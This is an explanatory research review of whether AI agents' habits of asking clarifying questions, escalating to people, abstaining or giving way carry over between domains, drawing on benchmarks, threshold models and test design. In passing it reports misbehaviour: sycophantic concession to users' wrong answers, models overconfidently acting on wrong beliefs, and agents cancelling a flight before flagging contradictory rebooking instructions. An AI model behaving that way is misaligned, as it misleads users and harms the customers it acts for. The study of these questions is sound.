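# Does a language model's tendency to defer and ask for help generalize across domains?

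## What asking for help and deferring mean, and what it would take for them to generalize

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Suppose a programmer asks one to write a parser, which is code that turns raw text into structured data. The instructions say the parser must return a fallback value whenever it fails, but they don't say what the value is. The agent can guess, perhaps by returning an empty string. It can search the project's tests or old bug reports for the value. Or it can stop and ask the programmer. This example comes from Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which contains 300 tasks built around such gaps and excludes any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess. Outside a test, the agent can't be sure whether the value is in another file or known only to the programmer.

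The same choice arises in research work. An analyst might ask an agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a database without saying how many seconds count as quick. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a travel search but leaves out preferences that may or may not be in their emails or calendar. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and agents who share work, describes a customer support case in which a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The support agent sends a person a short question with set answers, and a default applies if nobody replies in time.

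Both asking and keeping quiet have drawbacks. As Wang and colleagues point out, an early question lets the person answer while the agent gets on with other parts of the job. But one person may look after several agents at once, and a question that an agent could have settled by itself delays another that only the person can settle. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". That norm applies to every kind of work, but it is an empirical question whether a model that asks readily in one domain, meaning a kind of work with its own tasks, tools and conventions, also asks readily in another.

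### Asking, escalating, abstaining and giving way

Help-seeking means any act by which a model stops to get information or a decision from a person. When a model asks a clarifying question, it asks the user what they want or for a missing fact, and then still does the job itself. When it escalates, it hands a decision, or a whole case, to a person instead of acting on it.

Customer-service software needs to distinguish clearly between the two. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into small programs that check an agent's replies, counts a reply as escalation if it transfers the customer to a live human, opens a ticket for a human specialist or promises that a person will get in touch. Asking a clarifying question, refusing a request or giving the customer a phone number to call does not count. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) defines escalation more broadly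 as leaving the decision to a human, which an agent should do when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. It counts every action the agent takes without doing so as an implicit choice not to escalate.

Abstention is broader still. It means withholding an action or an answer because going ahead would be wrong or unjustified. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on chatbots, defines it as refusing to answer a query and argues that it should lead to asking the user for more information. For agents, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts refusing, asking for clarification and otherwise holding back a critical action, but gives no credit to an agent that halts silently. This definition suits the paper's purpose, but it means a model can get a high abstention score either by asking good questions or by flatly declining, and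 these two kinds of model are very different to work with.

The word "defer" is more ambiguous, because it can mean either leaving a decision to a person or adopting that person's opinion. The second is giving way, in which the model adopts the user's view or demand against its own evidence. Researchers usually call this sycophancy. The politeness of a reply doesn't show whether the model has given way. In an example from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A reply that sympathizes with the user's taste and then points out the poem's flaws is courteous and independent, while a curt "I like the poem" gives way.

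*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "unwarranted deference" as a form of sycophancy, in which the model leaves a judgment to the user when it should engage critically. This can look just like a considerate question. The difference is whether the person has knowledge or authority that the model lacks. The programmer knows or can decide the fallback value, while a user who insists on a wrong answer to a logic puzzle has neither kind of input to offer.

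Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pressed eight models to accept wrong answers of that kind, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the hard puzzles, the models conceded in 3.5% of conversations when they could solve the puzzle on their own and in 35.5% when they could not. Only concessions on puzzles the model could solve count as giving way in the strict sense. A model that could not solve the puzzle resembles an agent that lacks a fact, except that it accepts the user's answer without saying that it could not check it.

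### How researchers test agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to test many models. Agents are harder to score than chatbots because they work over many turns, call tools and change the state of whatever they are working on, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Researchers therefore often test them in a sandbox, a copy of the real software where deleting a file or cancelling a flight does no harm.

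A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, its tools and its way of reaching a person. The harness can affect how often the model asks for help. A model may use a tool for asking questions if it has one, but otherwise it has to stop working and write to the user. If a coding test provides this tool and a support test does not, a difference in how often the model asks may be due entirely to the tool rather than the domain.

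Paying people to answer a model's questions over thousands of runs is expensive, so most benchmarks use a simulated user, usually a second language model. Elfeki and colleagues tightly restrict what theirs can say. Each of their tasks has three to five hidden blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that only a person can resolve. The simulated user compares each question with the list of blockers, then returns either the hidden information or the words "irrelevant question".

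*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a second model play one of 44 characters, such as a retired person in no hurry, who restates the task in their own words and answers up to five questions in character. This makes the test more realistic but the answers less reliable, since 78% of them added details that were not in the original task and 9% conflicted with it. A model that asks a sensible question can therefore end up worse informed.

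### How often a model asks, and whether it asks at the right times

The simplest measurement is the ask rate, the share of tasks on which a model asks at least one question or escalates. It measures the model's tendency to ask for help, but not its judgment, which means asking when the task calls for it and otherwise continuing without asking.

Li and colleagues tested nine models, which asked their simulated users 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some questions about stated requirements were probably requests for confirmation, which a cautious user may well want. Even so, the models that asked the most questions did not have the highest share about omitted requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, 15% of them about an omitted requirement,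 while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65, 42% of them about one.

To measure judgment, a benchmark has to penalize a model both for failing to ask when it needs help and for asking unnecessary questions. Elfeki and colleagues use a score called Ask-F1, which combines the relevance of a model's questions with the share of blockers they resolve. Liu and colleagues write every task in two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always abstains therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

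The two best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored almost the same, at 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. By this measure, their judgment was about equally good, but Gemini leaned toward action and Opus toward restraint. Evidence that either judgment or leaning generalizes across domains would not establish whether the other does.

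### Four meanings of "it generalizes"

People who say that a model's help-seeking generalizes may be making any of four claims, about level, order, pattern or transfer.

**Level** generalizes if a model asks at a similar rate across domains, for example on about 40% of both coding tasks and support cases. This is a demanding claim, and equal rates are not always desirable. If half of all coding tasks contain a real gap and only a tenth of support cases do, a model with perfect judgment would ask five times as often in coding, so equal rates would suggest a problem. Results on giving way to users are also discouraging for this claim. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models took up the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts but endorsed the user's personal choices in 77.0%, and the kind of task explained about 3.5 times as much of the variation as the model family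 did.

**Order.** The models that ask most in one domain also ask most in another, whatever happens to the level. The term for this is rank-order consistency. The following figures are invented:

| Model | Ask rate in coding | Ask rate in customer support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 24% |
| B | 35% | 11% |
| C | 10% | 3% |

Here the order holds perfectly and the level does not hold at all. Anyone who used the coding column to predict how often model A would interrupt a support team would be out by a factor of more than two, but would still be right that A interrupts more than B. (Three models fall into the same order by pure luck one time in six, so a real comparison needs more of them.)

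In Li and colleagues' results, models asked more often on one sort of task than the other but kept roughly the same order. Their agents worked in a web browser, either finding and comparing information or taking actions such as ordering food or sending an email. Every model asked more often on the action tasks. GPT-6 Astra went from 23.0% to 53.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 from 11.8% to 49.3% and MiniMax M3 from 4.6% to 40.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Opus ranked in the top two on both sorts of task, and Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the bottom two, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from seventh on information tasks to fourth on action tasks. This is a modest test of whether the order holds, because both sorts of task used the same harness and simulated users. The increase in asking was also partly due to what those users wanted. On action tasks, the agents asked in 78% of cases where the user had requested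 a review first, and in 16% of those where the user simply told the agent to act.

A model might show the same pattern in every domain, such as asking about missing facts but overlooking contradictions. Liu and colleagues found that models differ in this way. GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 51.4% of the pairs with a missing detail but only 18.8% of those with conflicting instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 managed 55.3% and 68.6%. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 pairs, and the pairs mix many kinds of work, so they cannot show whether either model's pattern would hold if coding and customer support were tested separately. Elfeki and colleagues do claim stable patterns across two domains, coding and database queries. They report that GPT models act confidently on wrong beliefs, while Claude often recognizes that it is stuck and submits an answer anyway. Such patterns could persist across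 domains even if the ranking of models changed completely.

**Transfer** means that training a model to ask in one domain changes what it does in a domain where it had no such training. This is a causal claim, and none of the other three implies it. Several models might rank in the same order in every domain because their developers trained each one separately for each kind of work. In that case, more training in coding would not change how they behave in customer support. Wen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether abstention could be a "meta-capability" that extends across tasks and domains, and reported that researchers disagreed about whether training could produce one. Elfeki and colleagues have since trained a mid-sized model on database tasks and found that it asked better questions in coding. They also found improvement on database tasks after training on coding.

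### What depends on the answer

A company that has tested a model thoroughly as a coding agent may now want it to handle refunds. If the level carries over, the company can use the coding test to estimate roughly how many staff it needs to answer the model's questions. Staff availability matters in practice; Wang and colleagues note that the restaurant-booking firm OpenTable can adjust its support agents' thresholds for escalation when staff are scarce. If only the order carries over, the company can use the coding test to choose between models but has to measure the rate again for refunds. If the pattern is stable, the company would know which gaps to guard against, for instance by having a separate program look for contradictory instructions before the agent starts. Transfer matters more to developers, because it would let them train the habit where good tasks are plentiful and expect to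 see it elsewhere.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted how readily it escalated, and they recommend measuring this before deployment. But each measurement covers a particular domain, and few companies will build a new benchmark for every job they give an agent. Using a coding test to judge an agent that books travel can harm customers if the result doesn't generalize. Liu and colleagues watched seven models cancel a flight before flagging that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, so a real traveller would have lost the seat before hearing of any problem.

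## Separating willingness to ask from confidence in the answer

A model that seldom asks for help may be willing to take risks, or it may just be confident in its answers. Either could produce the same ask rate. *Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, proposes a rule that separates the two, in which a model escalates when the estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. A model with a stable willingness to ask should have a stable threshold.

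### When escalating costs less than acting

Suppose an agent has predicted whether a hotel guest will cancel, and must either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. Let E be the cost of escalating, which is mostly the person's time, and W the larger cost of acting on a wrong prediction. Acting on a right one costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, so escalating is cheaper when

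E < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < 1 − E/W.

The best threshold is therefore 1 − E/W. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If an escalation counts as a loss of one unit, an agent with a 90% chance of being right expects to lose 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units by acting, so it should act. With a 60% chance, it expects to lose 1.6 units by acting, so it should escalate. At 75%, the two options have the same expected loss. The threshold is 50% if errors are twice as bad as escalations, and 95% if they are twenty times as bad.

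The paper's first theorem is that no other threshold does as well if the agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount. If the agent overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points and applies the 75% threshold, it will act whenever its true chance is above 65%. When its true chance is 70%, acting loses 1.2 units on average, while escalating loses 1. If it underestimates by ten points, it will escalate when its true chance is 80%, although acting would lose only 0.8 units on average. The expected loss grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

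An agent that asks for help when its confidence is below 75%, but is overconfident by ten points, behaves exactly like a well-calibrated agent with a 65% threshold. Counting escalations can't distinguish the two, so researchers who want to measure willingness to ask also have to measure or control the agent's confidence.

The formula also assumes that the person always decides correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns agents that can pass work to a more reliable one, drops this assumption. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold on the final step becomes q − E/W. With a helper who is right 90% of the time and the same E and W as before, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Because mistakes do more harm in some domains and the people available know more in others, a sensible agent would use different thresholds in different domains, and a threshold that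 changes between them may be a sign of good judgment.

### One threshold, two ask rates

Even a threshold that never moves can produce very different ask rates. Take an invented agent with a fixed threshold of 75% and 100 tasks in each of two domains:

| Agent's confidence | Coding tasks | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 15 |
| 80% | 30 | 25 |
| 65% | 15 | 35 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 |

The agent asks about every task in the bottom two rows, which gives an ask rate of 20% in coding and 60% in research. It asks more in research only because it is less confident there, so unequal ask rates do not by themselves refute a stable disposition. Similar rates do not establish one either. If the agent's threshold were 75% in coding and 60% in research, it would ask about 20 coding tasks and 25 research tasks, and its ask rates would be similar despite the 15-point difference in threshold.

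When many tasks lie close to the threshold, a small change in confidence changes many decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. Over the series, Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimates of its chances of success fell only slightly, but the share of contracts it accepted fell steeply, to about half.

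An experiment in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) closely resembles the invented example. Matsnev instructed five models to rate how incomplete a user's request was, from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification whenever the rating reached 0.5. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 10.5% of the incomplete requests in a simulated online shop and 48.4% of those in a simulated household. GLM-4.7 asked more often in the shop (82.9%) than in the household (60.9%). Every model was given the same threshold in both settings, so the differences probably come from how the models rated the requests.

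Matsnev had the models report this rating separately from their confidence in the next action, because low confidence has two sources that call for different responses. An agent shopping for a shirt may struggle to choose among many similar products, or it may not know what colour the user wants. Both problems lower its chance of buying the right shirt, and the cost model accounts only for that chance. But the agent should ask the user a question only when it doesn't know the colour.

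### Measuring the threshold

To address the problem of unknown confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models a figure to rely on. They built tasks from four large datasets of recorded human decisions. Depending on the task, the model had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a user would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what people had done.

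Each case came with a signal, a sentence reporting how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. For a loan, it might report that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the first of two turns, the model gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The standard prompt did not mention costs.

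The researchers varied the accuracy in the signal and measured how each model's escalation rate changed. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate. The table lists this threshold for all eight models, and how often six of them escalated on a fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Escalation rate on ethical dilemmas, with signal |
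|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 93.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 97.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 96.5% |

A higher threshold means more escalation, although the paper's introduction mistakenly states the reverse. A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though several did so unevenly.

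Models from the same developer differed widely, by 25 points between the two Qwen models, 38 between the two GPT-5 models and more than 30 between the two Mistral models. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano was more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini.

The ethical dilemmas asked which group of people a self-driving car should save, and the correct answer was again defined as the one a person had given. Escalation rates ranged from 68% to 98% with the signal and from 71% to 100% without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. For most of the models, low accuracy is a simpler explanation. Even with the signal, their predictions matched the human answers only 61% to 70% of the time, so any model with a threshold above 80% would escalate most of these cases regardless of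 subject.

Qwen3.5-9B is more informative. It predicted 61% of the human answers correctly, above its threshold of 56%, so its fitted line implies that it should have escalated fewer than half of the dilemmas, yet it escalated 68%. The margin is modest, but either the ethical content made the model more cautious or the model did not rely on the signal as the method assumes. The order of the models also changed. Mistral Small had the third-lowest threshold of the six but escalated most often, though the top four were within five points of one another.

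### Confidence without the signal

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the tasks without the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type.

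GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but large errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. With a fixed threshold, these errors would lead the model to hand over loans it could have handled and to act on comments it had misjudged. Testing its calibration on loans alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about comments. Qwen3.5-9B was more consistent, overestimating its accuracy on nearly every type of case, by as much as 41 points.

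Across the eight models, self-estimates and thresholds were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B rated its own accuracy highest but still escalated often, whereas GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most types of case but acted readily. This supports treating confidence and willingness to ask as separate traits, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

This way of inferring self-estimates works only if a model applies the same threshold with and without the signal. If GPT-5-mini became more cautious about loans when it had no accuracy figure, perhaps because lending mistakes seem expensive, that caution would look like low confidence. Some of the swing from −38 to +27 points could therefore come from a change in threshold.

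Models are also overconfident when asked directly about their chances of success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were too optimistic. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 points and GLM-5.2 by 13. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 41 and 15 points because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates. A model that asks for help only when its predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold would therefore ask too seldom, and the problem would be slightly worse on the harder tasks.

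But a model's stated confidence may not cleanly measure how likely it thinks it is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only later told them that they could withhold the answer. The ratings predicted whether a model would withhold its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models without step-by-step reasoning, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, a researcher who adjusts ask rates for it also removes some of the willingness they want to measure. Researchers can largely avoid this by supplying the accuracy from outside, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did.

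### Whether models really apply a threshold

The cost model describes what an agent ought to do, and a real model might do something else. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that models do compare confidence with a threshold. They gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain, and measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and Gemma 3 27B when its confidence was about 38%. GPT-4o got more questions right in the first round (63.7% against Gemma's 55.1%) but abstained about twice as often in the second, so its caution did not come from knowing less.

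Kumaran and colleagues then altered Gemma's internal activity along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. They attribute about two-thirds of this effect to the change in confidence and a quarter to a change in how the model acted on it. The experiment supports the two-part model, but all the questions came from one dataset, so it doesn't show whether a threshold carries over to another domain.

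*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much worse for the cost model. Models received one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, which varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The best confidence threshold for answering is the penalty divided by one plus the penalty, or about 91% at a penalty of 10. This is the same formula as before, since abstaining gives up one point and an error gives up one point plus the penalty. Yet the models kept answering almost everything as the penalties rose. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they made the choice their stated confidence called for on 12% to 62% of questions.

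Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models' decisions about coding contracts were nearly all consistent with a threshold. The two findings are compatible, because the researchers compared the models with different standards. Barkan and colleagues looked for whatever threshold best fitted each model's choices, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the one that the penalties called for. A model can keep to a threshold and still fail to raise it when mistakes become more expensive. (A good fit is also easy to get for a model that accepts nearly every contract, since a threshold close to zero will do.)

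### Is the threshold a property of the model?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that escalation behaviour is "a model-specific property". Their experiment clearly supports this in the sense that models differ from one another, since some escalated far more than others given the same stated accuracy. The phrase could also mean that each model keeps the same threshold across domains, but the published thresholds cannot show that. The researchers fitted each line to results pooled across datasets, which gives every model a single threshold even if its threshold actually varies by domain. A model that used a threshold of 60% for hotel bookings and 90% for loans might be assigned one of around 75%, which would be wrong for both.

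Pooling also affects the comparison between models. Content filters kept GPT-5-mini from taking the film task, which GPT-5-nano did take, so some of the 38-point gap between them could come from the missing task. The paper plots escalation against accuracy over the four datasets but doesn't report a threshold for each one. Fitting a separate line for each model and dataset would be an easy and direct test of whether thresholds carry over, since the paper says all the data are public. The threshold is not fixed, since the researchers could shift it by stating costs, allowing more reasoning or training the model.

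Three models appear both in these results and in those of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, so the two studies can be roughly compared. Two of the three, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, were among the more cautious models on the human-decision tasks, such as bookings and loans. Their implicit thresholds there were 91% and 92%, almost exactly what the exam called for at a penalty of 10. Their average stated confidence on the exam was 51% and 77%, so with the same thresholds they should have abstained on most questions. Instead, they often answered, and with penalties of 10 or more they made the choice that their confidence called for only 19% and 27% of the time.

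This counts against a single threshold that a model applies everywhere, but it doesn't show that the change of subject caused the difference. In the exam, the models couldn't hand the decision to a person and had to judge their own chances of being right without an accuracy signal. They may also have learned in training to always answer exam questions. To isolate the effect of the domain, a researcher would have to keep the accuracy signal, the penalties and the way of reaching a person the same across domains, and estimate the threshold separately in each.

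## Building tests whose results can be compared across domains

Real tasks seldom come with an estimate of the agent's likely accuracy. Most tests of help-seeking therefore give the agent a task that is missing information only a person can supply, and record what the agent does. To compare two domains this way, the need for help must be equally real in both, and the score must mean the same thing.

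### Making a task that needs a question

The revised version of *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from tasks that models could already do. The software tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of repairs to real code projects. The database tasks come from BIRD, in which an agent turns a question in English into a query in the database language SQL. When no information was missing, the best models could solve about 85% of the selected tasks within three attempts.

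An annotator who knows the field then creates the gaps, such as the unstated fallback value in the parser task and the missing time limit for "quick pit stops" in the database task. Each fact deleted from the instructions must also be absent from the code, the tests, the database and the notes on business terms, where an agent might find it. The researchers squash each software project's edit history so the agent can't look up an earlier version. They also forbid placeholders such as "TODO", which would show the agent where to ask.

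About 42% of the blockers are missing facts like these. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in "the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern California ones.

Each blocker has an entry in a hidden registry that describes the gap and lists the exact answer and several phrasings of a question that should get it. For the pit stops, the answer might be "under 25 seconds" (an invented figure) and one phrasing might be "What duration counts as quick?"

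A blocker has to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, arise naturally from the task and make the result wrong if nobody resolves it. It must have one exact answer, which appears nowhere else, can't be guessed and doesn't give away the answer to another blocker. Common defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, are excluded because they can be guessed. An empty string as the parser's fallback value would presumably be excluded too, since many programmers would try that first.

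Each task then goes through two automated checks. When the reference models cannot ask, they must pass the task no more than 5% of the time. If they pass the pit-stop task more often than that, they are finding or guessing the threshold. When they receive all the answers at the start, at least one model must come close to a 90% pass rate. If none does, the task may be broken or too hard, and failures on it would not be evidence about asking. Human auditors also review every task in five or six rounds.

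The last component is the second language model described earlier, which answers the agent's questions by matching each one against the registry. Human annotators agreed that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the questions they judged relevant. It rejects questions that are too broad and answers at most one blocker per question. An agent that asks for the fallback value and a timeout in the same sentence would therefore get only one of them, although a helpful colleague would supply both. To some extent, the benchmark rewards how an agent asks as well as its judgment about when to ask.

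### Counting needless questions

If a score counted only the blockers an agent resolved, the agent could do well by asking about everything. If it counted only the share of questions that were relevant, the agent could ask one safe question and guess the rest. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

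Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent that resolves four of a task's five blockers but asks 50 questions. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give 44%. The table adds two invented agents working on the same task.

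| Agent | Questions | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Asks once | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

The agent that asks once scores more than twice as high as the one that asks 50 questions, though it resolves a quarter as many blockers. That ranking may be fair if the person answering is a busy engineer, but it's harder to defend if each unresolved blocker could send a payment to the wrong account. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight in every domain, and that balance between avoiding interruptions and resolving blockers may suit some kinds of work better than others. Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers apply their own weights.

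To measure the tendency to ask, a study also needs the number of questions per task. Every task in HIL-BENCH contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent refrains from asking when there are none. Recall would be undefined on such a task, since it would be zero divided by zero.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

AGENTABSTAIN, by Liu and colleagues, also covers complete tasks. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The second version leaves out the booking code, and the inbox holds several plausible boarding passes, so the agent should ask which one the user wants. Other pairs keep the wording the same and change the data or the tools. For example, a location log may contain contradictory entries, or the only tool for a necessary check may be missing.

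The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that chooses at random, acting with probability *a* whichever version it sees, gets both right with probability *a* × (1 − *a*), which reaches its maximum of 25% at *a* = 0.5. To score higher, an agent has to respond to the detail that differs between the two versions.

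An agent can still fail a pair because it lacks the skill to do the complete version. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the conditioned abstention rate, which is the share of altered versions an agent handles correctly among the pairs whose complete version it passed. Suppose one agent passes the complete version in 80 of 100 pairs and abstains correctly in 48 of those 80. Its paired accuracy is 48% and its conditioned abstention rate is 48/80, or 60%. A second agent passes 60 complete versions and abstains correctly in 42 of those pairs. Its paired accuracy is lower, at 42%, because it can do fewer of the tasks, but its conditioned rate is higher, at 70%, because it abstains more reliably on altered versions of the tasks it can do.

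The conditioned rate has to be read alongside paired accuracy, because it doesn't penalize needless refusals. An agent that refuses at random 90% of the time would have a conditioned rate of 90%, since it abstains on 90% of the altered versions regardless of what it did on the complete ones. Its paired accuracy would be only 9%.

Software generated these pairs, so their quality needed checking. For each complete version, the software ran the planned sequence of tool calls in the sandbox to confirm that it worked. Annotators then reviewed 140 of the 263 pairs, and a majority judged 136 of them well designed. The first-round annotators were authors on the paper, but the second-round annotators, who reviewed 40 pairs, were not.

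A study of help-seeking that used this design would have to score questions and refusals separately, because AGENTABSTAIN accepts both equally. It would also need enough pairs in each domain. AGENTABSTAIN's 263 pairs cover 42 simulated environments, and some, such as smart home and weather alerts, appear in three pairs or fewer.

### What else changes with the domain

A model's ask rate can differ between domains for reasons unrelated to its disposition, even when the tasks and scoring are good.

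Tasks in different domains can differ in difficulty. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if at least two of three moderately capable models solved it with complete information. It then introduced faults into the user's request, such as a false assumption or a missing value, and measured each model's loss relative to its own score on the intact tasks. HIL-BENCH uses a looser filter, because a single strong model can satisfy the second check. Its domains still differ somewhat in difficulty, and with all the answers supplied, GPT-5.4 solved 86.0% of the database tasks but only 67.3% of the software tasks. One remedy is to compare a model's asking only on tasks it solves when nothing is missing, much as the conditioned abstention rate does.

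Gaps may also be easier to notice in one domain than in another. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database questions and a way to ask for help, but no access to the database. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database, because most gaps became apparent only once the model had seen the data. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the question itself. The benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, suggests that gaps are easier to recognize in database work than in coding, where models know many common patterns and tend to fill a gap with one of them.

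Scores can also differ between domains because the mix of gaps differs. Contradictions make up 31.3% of the software blockers in HIL-BENCH but 13.4% of the database blockers. A model that asked for help with 20% of contradictions and 60% of other blockers in both domains would have a recall of about 47% on software and 55% on databases, even though its behaviour was the same. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the domains separately for each type of gap. They can also create the gaps by the same procedure in every domain. Scale AI's *LHAW* does this by removing goals, constraints, inputs or context, at a chosen level of severity, from existing tasks in office work, software repair and general tool use.

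The downsides of asking for help can differ between domains even when no prompt states them. In HIL-BENCH, the agent gets an answer immediately and continues. In AGENTABSTAIN, a clarifying question ends the run, so an agent trying to finish the task has a reason not to ask. A customer who is already chatting with an agent is also easier to consult than an engineer who has left for the day. Tests can hold these downsides constant by stating the same ones in the prompt and handling questions the same way in every domain. They can also vary the stated downsides and measure how much the ask rate changes.

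The tools and instructions around the model are easier to control, though seldom completely. According to Scale Labs, every model in HIL-BENCH gets the same basic harness and the same limit on steps. The instructions also tell it that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. But the database tasks add special tools for exploring the data and looking up business terms. Because of these tools, a difference between the two domains could partly reflect what the agents were able to see. (The explicit invitation to ask probably also raises the ask rate above what the same models would show in ordinary use.)

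Simulated users also differ between tests. HIL-BENCH uses the same strict matching model in both domains. Bao and colleagues instead used five characters, including a precise "rational" user, an "avoidant" one who hesitates to give details and a "dependent" one who keeps asking the agent what it would suggest. How much clarification helped depended on the character, so a comparison of coding with customer support should use the same characters in both or report the results for each character separately. The effect of clarification also depended on the environment. Questions and answers improved results where the agent could inspect the system it was working on, but made them worse with outside services whose workings it couldn't see. The researchers attribute the harm to the extra text the agent had to keep track of.

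### Three statistics for consistency

Once the tests are comparable, researchers need a way to say how consistent the models are. Take four models with these invented ask rates:

| Model | Coding | Customer support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
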